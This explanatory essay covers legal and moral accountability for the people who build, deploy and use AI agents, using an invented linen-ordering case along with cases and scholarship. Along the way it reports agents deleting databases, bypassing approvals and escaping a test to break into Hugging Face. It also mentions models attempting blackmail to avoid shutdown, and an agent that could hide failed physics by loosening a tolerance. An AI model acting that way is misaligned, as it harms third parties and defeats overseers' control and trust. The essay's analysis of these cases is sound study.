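# Accountability for the people who develop, deploy and use advanced AI, and the incentives that shape it

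## What it means to hold someone accountable for an AI system's conduct

Accountability for AI concerns who must answer when an AI system does harm, to whom, and with what consequences. It applies to the people who train AI models, build products on them, deploy those products or give them instructions. Most of the law and procedure that applies to these people is older than AI. It is now strained by the spread of AI agents, which take actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. An ordinary chatbot produces text that a human may or may not act on, whereas an agent can place an order or delete a file itself.

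In an invented case, a hotel chain uses an AI agent to reorder bed linen, and the agent has a login to a small supplier's ordering system. The login also allows the agent to delete records, which nobody has either instructed or forbidden it to do. When an order fails because the supplier's database contains duplicate entries, the agent deletes the duplicates along with four years of invoices and customer orders. The supplier loses two weeks of trade and estimates its loss at £200,000.

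Real incidents look much like this. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a working group of lawyers, mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. The group also heard of an agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval for the release from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval.

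### Bovens's definition

Much of the writing on AI accountability borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration who had the institutions of the European Union in mind. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a regulator or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

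Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough for accountability, without possible consequences. Bovens argues that the definition should include the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The sanction need only be possible, so a court that hears the hotel chain and clears it has still held it to account. Sanctions can include a forced resignation or a career ruined by bad publicity, as well as fines. An ombudsman with no power to punish can also serve as a forum if some other body can act on the findings.

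Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum that a public body may face (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), each of which asks for different information and applies different criteria. In the hotel chain's case, a court would ask about the supplier's money, a data protection regulator about any personal details in the deleted orders, and the chain's own board about the bill. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, therefore makes the standards of judgment a separate element of the accountability relation, and treats the relation as broken if any element is missing.

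The actor has to be a person or an organisation rather than the agent itself. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies nearly the same test to AI systems and concludes that too often nobody can question them or discuss their conduct with them, let alone sanction them. The purchasing agent might well produce an explanation of why it deleted the records, but IMDA cautions that such text is itself statistical output and may not match the process that led to the act. The agent also cannot be fined.

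Accountability is often confused with causal responsibility, moral responsibility, liability and transparency. Causal responsibility concerns what brought the harm about, which here includes the agent's delete command, the login with too many rights and the supplier's lack of a recent backup. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. A manager who gave the agent full rights to save an afternoon's work may deserve some, while the clerk who typed an order for 400 sheets deserves none. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or suffer punishment for it. It can exist without blame, since the hotel chain might owe the supplier money under their contract even if no employee did anything wrong. Transparency is disclosure. The chain could publish the agent's complete log on its website and still answer to nobody, since, as Bovens points out, openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular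 forum. The chain becomes accountable when its managers must explain that log to someone who can judge them and impose consequences.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which is a broader idea. Restricting the agent's login in advance is control. Accountability concerns what someone has already done, though a manager may restrict the login because they expect to be held accountable.

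### The people in the chain

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reduces designing an accountability scheme to deciding who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. With AI agents, even deciding who is accountable is hard. IMDA lists what each party in the supply chain can and cannot control. The table below applies that list to the linen case and adds a supervisor and an outside tester.

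| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | How the model behaved in training and safety tests; little about hotels or linen | Training data, model design, built-in guardrails |
| Company that builds the purchasing agent on the model | How the agent breaks up a task and which tools it can call | The agent's standing instructions, its tools, its approval features |
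| Deployer (the hotel chain) | Its own purchasing routines and the quality of its own data | The agent's permissions, the jobs it gets, the rules for human oversight |
| Supervisor (the purchasing manager) | What the approval screen displays | Approval or refusal at set points |
| User (the clerk) | What the hotels need | The wording of the instruction |
| Outside tester | Results for the version it had access to | Its own findings, but not the release |
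| Person harmed (the linen supplier) | The damage; next to nothing about the cause | Its own backups and security, and whether to seek a remedy |

The firm that trains the model and the firm that builds the agent both count as developers, and one company can hold several of these roles at once. Real chains can also include the firms that supply the agent's tools and those that run the software coordinating its steps, both of which are on IMDA's full list.

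The parties at the top of the table have more control over the model's basic behaviour but know less about the job it is actually used for. IMDA regards model developers as often best placed to shape an agent's safety properties, but they see little of where it will be used. The hotel chain knows exactly where the agent is used but cannot retrain the model.

Information that would close this gap often does not reach the people who need it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons, each of which fits the linen case. The developer may have seen the model delete files to clear an error during testing and kept quiet, most likely for commercial reasons, or it may never have noticed the behaviour. Or the model and the login may each have been harmless until someone put them together, in which case no single party created the risk. The paper calls the result "accountability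 fragmentation" and argues for dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. That seems fair, but it would be hard for a forum to apply, because it would have to establish four separate facts about every party. The forum may not even know who all the parties are, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the empirical record of how organisations in these chains relate to one another as underdeveloped.

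A company with bargaining power can write contracts that say agents sometimes act unexpectedly and make the customer accountable for whatever they do. IMDA's group feared that if every company in the chain did this, the burden would fall on the end user. Contracts also generally bind only those who sign them. The linen supplier has a contract with the hotel chain but not with the two developers.

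In public administration, a version of this difficulty has long been known as the problem of many hands. When many people each contributed a little to an outcome, it is hard to blame any of them. Bovens writes that courts often get round this by holding the organisation as a whole to account, without settling which official did what. He thinks it morally better to judge each person on their own contribution, but that requires far more facts. Holding the organisation to account works well within the hotel chain, because a court need not choose between the manager and the clerk. It helps much less between the chain and the two developers, because the court must still decide which organisation to hold to account.

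### Four steps, all of which must succeed

For anyone in the chain to be held accountable, the harm has to become known, and someone has to trace it to a person or an organisation. A forum then has to judge that party's conduct by some standard. Finally, a consequence has to follow that is large enough to matter to whoever bears it. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who divides accountability into similar parts: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and having the capability to sanction.

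Any of these can fail in the linen case. The supplier may blame a faulty disk for the missing records and never tell the hotel chain. (A subtler harm, such as an agent underpaying a thousand suppliers by 1% each time, might go unnoticed for years.) If the supplier does find the delete command, the log will show the hotel chain's login, but not whether the fault lay in the model, the agent's design or the permissions. Some philosophers go further and suppose there is a responsibility gap, in which no human meets the conditions for being responsible.

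A judge who gets past that point has to decide what a careful company would have done, and IMDA's group found it difficult to say what level of safeguards is reasonable for a system designed to work without close direction. The party under scrutiny may not cooperate either. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which examines how people affected by AI demand answers, notes that those in charge may comply, offer partial change, deflect or refuse. And a company may treat a penalty of a few thousand pounds as a running cost.

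Because every step has to succeed, the whole is weaker than any part. Suppose that each step succeeds 70% of the time and that the steps are independent of one another:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Fewer than one harm in four would then lead to a consequence that matters. The 70% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. A scandal that makes headlines is probably both easier to trace and more likely to bring a heavy penalty. The overall rate would be 70% if the same cases passed every step, and could drop to zero if the failures fell on different cases. The rates can be multiplied without assuming independence if each one is the share of cases reaching a step that pass it.

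Improving only one step has a limited effect. If tracing became perfect and the other steps stayed at 70%, the overall rate would rise only to 34%. Raising all four to 90% would bring it to 66%. One very weak step can also keep the overall rate low when the others are strong. With three steps at 95% and one at 20%, the overall rate would be 17%.

These rates matter before any harm occurs because they shape incentives, which are what a person or company stands to gain or lose by acting one way rather than another. Suppose the hotel chain pays the supplier's full £200,000 if all four steps succeed, and nothing otherwise. At 24%, the chain's expected cost is about £48,000. The remaining £152,000 is an externality, the part of an activity's cost that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. Now suppose that a safer login would cost £60,000 and prevent one accident that is otherwise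 certain to happen. The login costs the two firms together less than the £200,000 loss it prevents, but a hotel chain that considered only its own finances would not buy it, because £60,000 is more than its expected cost of £48,000.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research by a large international team, describes the same mismatch for AI generally. Many of the potential harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to invest in safety when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. The report gives the example of non-consensual AI-generated intimate imagery. Its victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product.

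### Whether existing liability law is enough

Liability is the most familiar way to make the party that caused such costs bear them. AI companies already fall under contract law, criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract), and victims can sue. But Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether these frameworks can adequately address harms from AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, particularly as companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which also makes liability harder to assign. Responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and the growing use of agents with less human oversight adds to the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues say it remains unclear how these difficulties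 will affect liability in practice.

Lawyers who have worked through the doctrines tend to be more confident. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, covers only harms that nobody intended. According to a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement finds English law generally capable of addressing them. Most of IMDA's group likewise thought that the common law could handle many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. The group included academics, lawyers in private practice, and employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, who took part in a personal capacity but whose employers would gain from leaving the law as it is. Even so, members agreed that claimants would face serious difficulty and expense in proving what went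 wrong. They disagreed on whether this was the ordinary difficulty of any technical lawsuit, which courts learn to manage, or something much worse.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, leans towards the ordinary view. She told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that a court need not always look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, the court may infer fault from that alone. A purchasing agent that wipes four years of a supplier's records seems similar. A judge could infer that something had gone wrong, but would still have to decide whether the model developer, the agent's builder or the hotel chain should pay. The dispute is therefore mainly about tracing, the second of the four steps, rather than whether the law contains a suitable rule.

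One kind of case calls the rule itself into question. IMDA's group imagined a personal assistant agent that hacked a cloud provider's servers to get a document it needed to book its user into a popular class. The group accepted that this could happen even if every party had taken reasonable care. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds, deploys or uses one has foreseen and accepted the risk. The group did not settle who should bear the loss.

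## Tracing an AI system's action to a person

The hacking assistant resembles a case that philosophers have debated for two decades. Some hold that if nobody could foresee or control what a machine did, no person is responsible for it, so records cannot identify one. An older, more practical worry is that someone is responsible, but the way companies build and sell software makes that person hard to identify.

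### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In a 1996 essay, Helen Nissenbaum took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. She described four barriers that keep anyone from applying this test to computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, restates these barriers for machine learning.

The problem of many hands, which Bovens found in public administration, makes it hard to tell who caused what. Bugs make it hard to tell who was at fault, because if software companies treat errors as unavoidable, careless work looks like bad luck. The builder of the purchasing agent can then say that all agents sometimes delete the wrong thing. Blaming the computer puts a machine in the place of the person who should answer for the harm. The hotel chain might tell the supplier that "the AI" deleted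 its records, which is true but doesn't identify who allowed it to. Ownership without liability is the practice of selling software under terms that deny responsibility for what it does, so the company may not pay even when everyone knows who was at fault.

Nissenbaum feared that in more and more cases nobody would come forward, either because people were puzzled or because they preferred to stay quiet. Better records help reduce the confusion, but they do much less to make a company speak up when it knows what happened and its contract lets it stay silent.

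### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, argued that for some machines there is nobody to find. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among different actions.
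2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Without that foresight, neither of them has enough control over what it does.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual lists what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. A learning machine has no such list. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that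 he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this wait, and it can show that the learning method was sound and that waiting times fall on average. Some of these systems learn by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how they work and do not show that anyone built them badly.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

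Critics reply that whoever chose to put an unpredictable machine into service should answer for that choice. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different issue. For a court it may well be the main issue, since judges often ask whether a company should have sold or used a product at all. A related reply is that a manager who delegates to an agent lends it her own authority and remains responsible for how the agent uses it.

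These replies work best when the decision to deploy was careless, and another of Matthias's examples is harder for them. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose everyone knows this and the program saves many lives, but one healthy patient is told that she has cancer. Somebody chose to deploy the program, but it was a good decision, so it seems wrong to blame them, though the patient might still deserve an explanation and compensation.

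Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap he describes look wider than it is. Under strict liability, for instance, the owner of a tiger may have to compensate a person it bites, however good the cage was. Even if the first three steps of his argument are right, they show only that nobody deserves blame, and a legislature could still decide who must pay compensation.

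*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap. A culpability gap, the kind that Matthias described, exists when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, as after a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a machine's diagnosis. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for example because a private contractor built the system behind its decision. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it.

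Santoni de Sio and Mecacci disagree with Matthias that learning machines created the culpability gap. They argue that companies and bureaucracies had already produced it, because many people contribute to what an organization does. They also disagree with writers who call the gap a false problem, whom they call "deflationists". They think deflationists underestimate how much AI changes attributions of blame and overlook the other three gaps. If people can regularly escape blame, the public may look for a scapegoat, and the operator nearest the machine is an easy choice. Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone".

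Of the four gaps, only the culpability gap would make it impossible in principle to trace an action to a person. Better records and a duty to answer questions could narrow the gaps in explanation.

### Layers of intent

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, defends the deflationist side by pointing to how models are engineered. Training a model requires an objective function, a formula that scores the model's outputs, and a person always chooses either that formula or the process that produces it. Hilbert finds further human choices at four later layers. In the linen case, these would be the developer's selection of training data and feedback, the instructions and permissions the builder and the hotel chain gave the agent, the clerk's order, and the checks that somebody did or did not make once the agent was running.

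For each layer, Hilbert asks whether the conduct was that party's own, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear. A party's share is larger if its intention was more specific, or if it knew more or should have known more.

He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer of an ordinary die does not choose any particular roll, but does choose how many sides the die has and how they are weighted. The chance of rolling five sixes in a row is

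(1/6)⁵ = 1/7,776 ≈ 0.013%

Suppose a die injures someone if it lands on six five times in a row, and a million customers each roll one five times. The manufacturer should expect about 129 injuries, though it doesn't know who will be hurt. Similarly, a developer that knows its agents delete the wrong records once in ten thousand jobs can foresee that some customers will lose records, even if it can't foresee the deletion of a particular supplier's invoices.

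This is a good answer to the second step of Matthias's argument, which treats ignorance of the particular event as if it were ignorance of the risk. It is less helpful when nobody has seen that kind of failure before. Hilbert maintains that the chain of intention is unbroken in existing systems, and would break only if a machine could replace its own objectives with ones that did not come from any human input. But almost anything people make has human choices behind it. The person who decided that a model should learn to predict the next word intended something that had very little to do with a hotel chain's linen. Hilbert handles this by grading responsibility according to foreseeability, so the dispute over what people could have foreseen becomes a dispute over how much responsibility each person bears.

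He also accepts that these shares are hard to prove when several companies are involved. One remedy he suggests comes from the American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can prove otherwise.

Even if Hilbert's method finds the right people, the prospect of being found affects only them, not the agent. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks this makes delegating to an agent different in kind from delegating to an employee. His example is an agent rescuing a failed physics simulation. It could finish the job by loosening a numerical tolerance, which would hide that the physics had gone wrong. A scientist tempted by this shortcut knows that discovery could damage her career. The agent has no career to damage, though it might predict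 the harm to the project. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but that changes a piece of equipment and doesn't punish anyone.

DeBardeleben agrees that organisations should be liable, and he does not want to make the model a legal person. But he argues that liability does little unless it leads organisations to limit the agent before it acts. For example, the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. For the hotel chain, this would mean a separate check before any deletion.

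### "The AI did it" as a legal defence

Companies have already tried to blame the computer in court. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a ticket, travel, and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not refund the difference.

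Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. News reports attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

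Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada never told him. Only one company was involved, the chatbot's words appeared on that company's website, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot. The linen supplier has none of these advantages, so the case shows how a tribunal treats the excuse but gives little guidance on tracing an action through several companies.

California has a similar rule in Assembly Bill 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell described the bill as "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the bill's prohibition "narrow but targeted", which fits its wording better.

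The statute, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence (a reason to reject the claim even if its factual allegations are true) and may offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of another person or entity.

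Those exceptions address a concern of the bill's opponents. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would read the ban as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence of causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it affected, according to *AB 316*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The final text protects evidence on all three subjects.

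Under this law the hotel chain could not defend itself by saying the agent deleted the records on its own. It could still argue that no careful company would have expected a linen-ordering agent to delete invoices, that the model's developer had seen the behaviour in testing and kept quiet, or that the supplier should have had a backup. California has therefore barred Matthias's conclusion as a defence but still lets companies argue his premise about foresight.

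The change probably makes little difference in practice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) notes that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the forbidden defence, and that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The main benefit is that companies cannot spend years in court trying to establish the defence.

### The records an investigator needs

A rule against blaming the AI leaves open which person is responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this the problem of "thin" identity, which means connecting each of an AI agent's actions to a human principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. They compare it to rules that require banks to know who their customers are, so that the police can connect a suspicious payment to a person.

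An investigator in the linen case would start with the supplier's database, which recorded the delete command, the time and the hotel chain's login. If the agent, the clerk and the manager share that login, the entry doesn't show which of them gave the command. Each running copy of the agent therefore needs its own identifier, which the supplier's system must record.

An identifier is only a name, so another program could use it. A digital signature makes this much harder. The chain keeps a secret key and uses it to sign the agent's requests, and the supplier checks each signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who held the secret key, but not that the chain wanted the request made.

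To trace the action to a person, the investigator needs the record of authorisation, which should show who gave the agent its login, when, for what work and with which rights. In this case, it would identify the manager who granted full rights to save an afternoon. If the agent can delegate work to other agents, each delegation needs a similar entry.

A log of the agent's actions then shows what happened between the clerk's order and the deletion. It should contain the order, the agent's standing instructions, the model version, each command the agent sent and each reply it received. If the supplier's system returned an error about duplicate entries just before the delete command, the investigator can see what prompted the deletion. She can also see whether the builder instructed the agent to clear errors by any available means, which would move some responsibility away from the hotel chain.

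The table shows how these records might be spread across the companies in the linen case.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it can show | Can the supplier see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database log | The supplier | The command, the time and the login | Yes |
| Record of authorisation | The hotel chain | Who gave the agent its rights, and how broad they were | If the chain agrees or a court orders it |
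| Log of the agent's actions | The agent's builder, perhaps with a copy at the chain | What the clerk asked for and what the agent did, in order | If the company holding it agrees or a court orders it |
| Record of requests to the model | The model's developer | The version of the model, its input and its output | If the developer still has it and agrees, or a court orders it |

A victim with good logs can learn a lot about an attack without help. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions. But a victim's records cover what an intruder did on the victim's own machines, not the instructions it received elsewhere or the name of whoever approved them.

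The linen supplier has only its database log, and the companies that keep the other records are the ones it may want to sue. A court can order a company to disclose its records, but that doesn't help if the company never made them. These companies have a reason to keep few records. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who creates or uses agents risks liability for them and so, other things being equal, would prefer the agents' actions to be hard to trace. Logs also cost money to store and may contain personal data, so a company that deletes them after 30 days can give good reasons for doing so.

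Judges can reduce this advantage by inferring that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. When Air Canada failed to show what the bereavement fare would have been, Rivers inferred that it had no evidence against Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way and used that figure. An airline knows its own fares. The same inference would be less fair to a small company that had never recorded its agent's commands, unless a law or contract had required it to.

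### Copies, open-weight models and chains of agents

The records above depend on each company knowing which agents it is running and wanting others to know too. Arbel and colleagues use an invented story, set in 2030, to show what happens without that cooperation. An AI agent, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, offers to improve a man's slow internet connection, and he accepts. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on an OpenAI model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents based on Qwen, an open-weight model. They all exchange data with a network-mapping service that has its own AI agents.

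Three months later the FBI arrives, because the man's home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The logs show that an agent calling itself a particular build of Claude approved the arrangement, but nobody admits to having run it. The Qwen agents no longer exist. Every other system reports that it stayed within its instructions. (Whether anyone had the intent that computer-misuse law usually requires is a further problem.)

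Copying makes actions harder to trace because eighteen identical agents can have the same name and training but different jobs. Knowing that "Claude" approved the connection doesn't identify which agent did it. Separate identifiers would solve this for companies that use them honestly, but starting another copy is far easier than stealing a human identity. An agent can also disappear once it finishes its task, so anything not logged at the time is lost.

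Open-weight models make tracing harder still. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computer, where its developer keeps no log and may never learn that it is running. An investigator who establishes that the intruder was Qwen therefore knows who developed the model but not who ran it. Arbel and colleagues suggest one possible solution to the mystery in which a single person got around the safeguards of an OpenAI model, which then started fifteen Qwen agents, which in turn misled a Claude model. That person is unlikely to have given any of them a signed identifier.

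Website and database owners could refuse to deal with agents that have no verified identifier. The linen supplier could do this now if its software allowed it, and would lose little. Such a refusal would not stop an agent that enters through a security flaw, because that agent bypasses the identifier check.

When several honest companies are involved, each may have a good log of its own part. To join the logs, an investigator needs a common reference number that every agent passes on with its task. Without one, she has to match entries by time and content, which is slow and may be impossible if thousands of similar tasks were running at once. If one company keeps no log, the combined record can have a gap.

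Arbel and colleagues maintain that nobody can assess human negligence without first identifying the agent that acted and tying it to whoever sent it. This seems too strong, because a court might find that the network-mapping service was careless to offer connections without checking who owned them, whichever agent gave the final approval. A legislature could also adopt a rule, like the one for polluted land, that makes each company in the chain liable for a share unless it shows otherwise. Companies would then have a reason to keep logs they could use to clear themselves.

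### Whether agents themselves should be liable

Arbel and colleagues think that finding the human principal is not enough, because some principals are dead, abroad or too poor to pay, and others took all reasonable care. They ask readers to imagine that the law could punish only Walmart when a Walmart employee commits murder. Walmart could seldom have known what the employee was planning, whereas the employee could have chosen not to kill. They think that an AI agent with its own goals is in a similar position to the employee, and that the law should be able to penalise it directly.

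Doing so would require what they call "thick" identity. The law would have to sort the millions of running models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the punishment for Betty's misdeeds and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment does not deter Betty. If instead the twins are happy whenever either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to everything, and only punishing both will deter them. Seventeen copies of an agent could resemble either pair of twins, depending on whether they share goals.

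Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. Its acts would be legally valid only if they carried its digital certificate. The certificate could be traced to the owners, so it would also provide thin identity. The agents in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals. Because a fine would set back those goals, they would try to avoid one and would give authority only to other agents that shared their aims. A-corps that chose these agents badly would run out of money.

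In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a narrower case, mainly about agents whose owners are dead or impossible to identify. One example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They take their model from maritime law, which lets a court that can't reach a ship's owner seize the ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did. Similarly, a court might seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The comparison works better for funds than for software, because a ship is in only one place at a time, while a copy of the software may be running in another country.

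Hilbert thinks none of this is necessary. He and Arbel and colleagues disagree most clearly about experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that agents pursue goals that no human gave them. Hilbert replies that when a model blackmails someone to achieve a goal that a human gave it, that human's responsibility only increases. Both descriptions can be true of the same experiment, since a person may have chosen the goal without choosing the method.

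DeBardeleben doubts that threatening an AI agent with a penalty would work, because most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and whatever continuity an agent has usually comes from the software around the model. Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent doesn't need to be conscious for a penalty to work, as long as it pursues a goal, learns of the penalty and finds that the penalty gets in the way of that goal. They offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change. This is some evidence that models respond to penalties they are shown, but weaker evidence that an agent in the middle of a long task would check for them. DeBardeleben also warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off, which would make tracing harder.

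Personhood could also let human owners shift their liabilities to an AI system. Suppose the hotel chain turned its purchasing agent into an A-corp with £5,000 in the bank, the agent deleted the supplier's records, and the supplier won its £200,000 claim against the A-corp. Unless the law had required the A-corp to hold more money or insurance, the supplier would collect only £5,000. To get the rest, it would have to show that the hotel chain could reasonably have prevented the deletion, as it would have had to do if the A-corp did not exist.

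## How responsibility falls on operators, supervisors and users

When the companies behind an agent are hard to reach or protected by contract, blame tends to fall on the people closest to the system. In the linen case, these are the purchasing manager and the clerk. It makes sense to hold them accountable if they could have seen the problem and done something about it, but often they could not.

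### The duty to supervise

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. That class would include a program the hotel chain used to rank applicants for housekeeping jobs, but probably not the linen agent.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system, which is the developer's job. The developer must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

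- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, the hotel chain, as the deployer, would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system, suspend it if it seemed to present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and they fall on the company rather than the supervisor. An employer can still discipline a supervisor who misses something, and ordinary criminal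 law still applies to her.

None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply to recruitment and similar uses from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. So no regulator has yet had to decide whether a supervisor could in practice do what Article 14 describes.

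### Whether people can do it

Psychologists were studying the problem long before the Act. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to watch a set of gauges. Some students had a computer that alerted them to problems and was usually right. When it failed to raise an alert, they noticed 59% of the problems, compared with 97% for students who had no computer.

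Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 45% of the time. Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions helped, but 20% is hard to call effective oversight. The results give some support to Article 26's requirement that supervisors be competent, though even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

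Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks rules that require human oversight of algorithms can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies, which typically allow a public agency to use a risky algorithm if a human has the final say. If people can't catch the algorithm's errors, the requirement makes it look acceptable without making it safer, so an agency may adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. Green wants agencies to show, with evidence, that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval before using it.

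This criticism is less damaging to the EU Act than to a law that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, testing and record-keeping. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors supervisors catch, which Green would want to know.

Some oversight does work. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer automation-bias errors. Expecting to answer for a decision can evidently make a supervisor more careful, at least when the correct reading is on a gauge in front of her.

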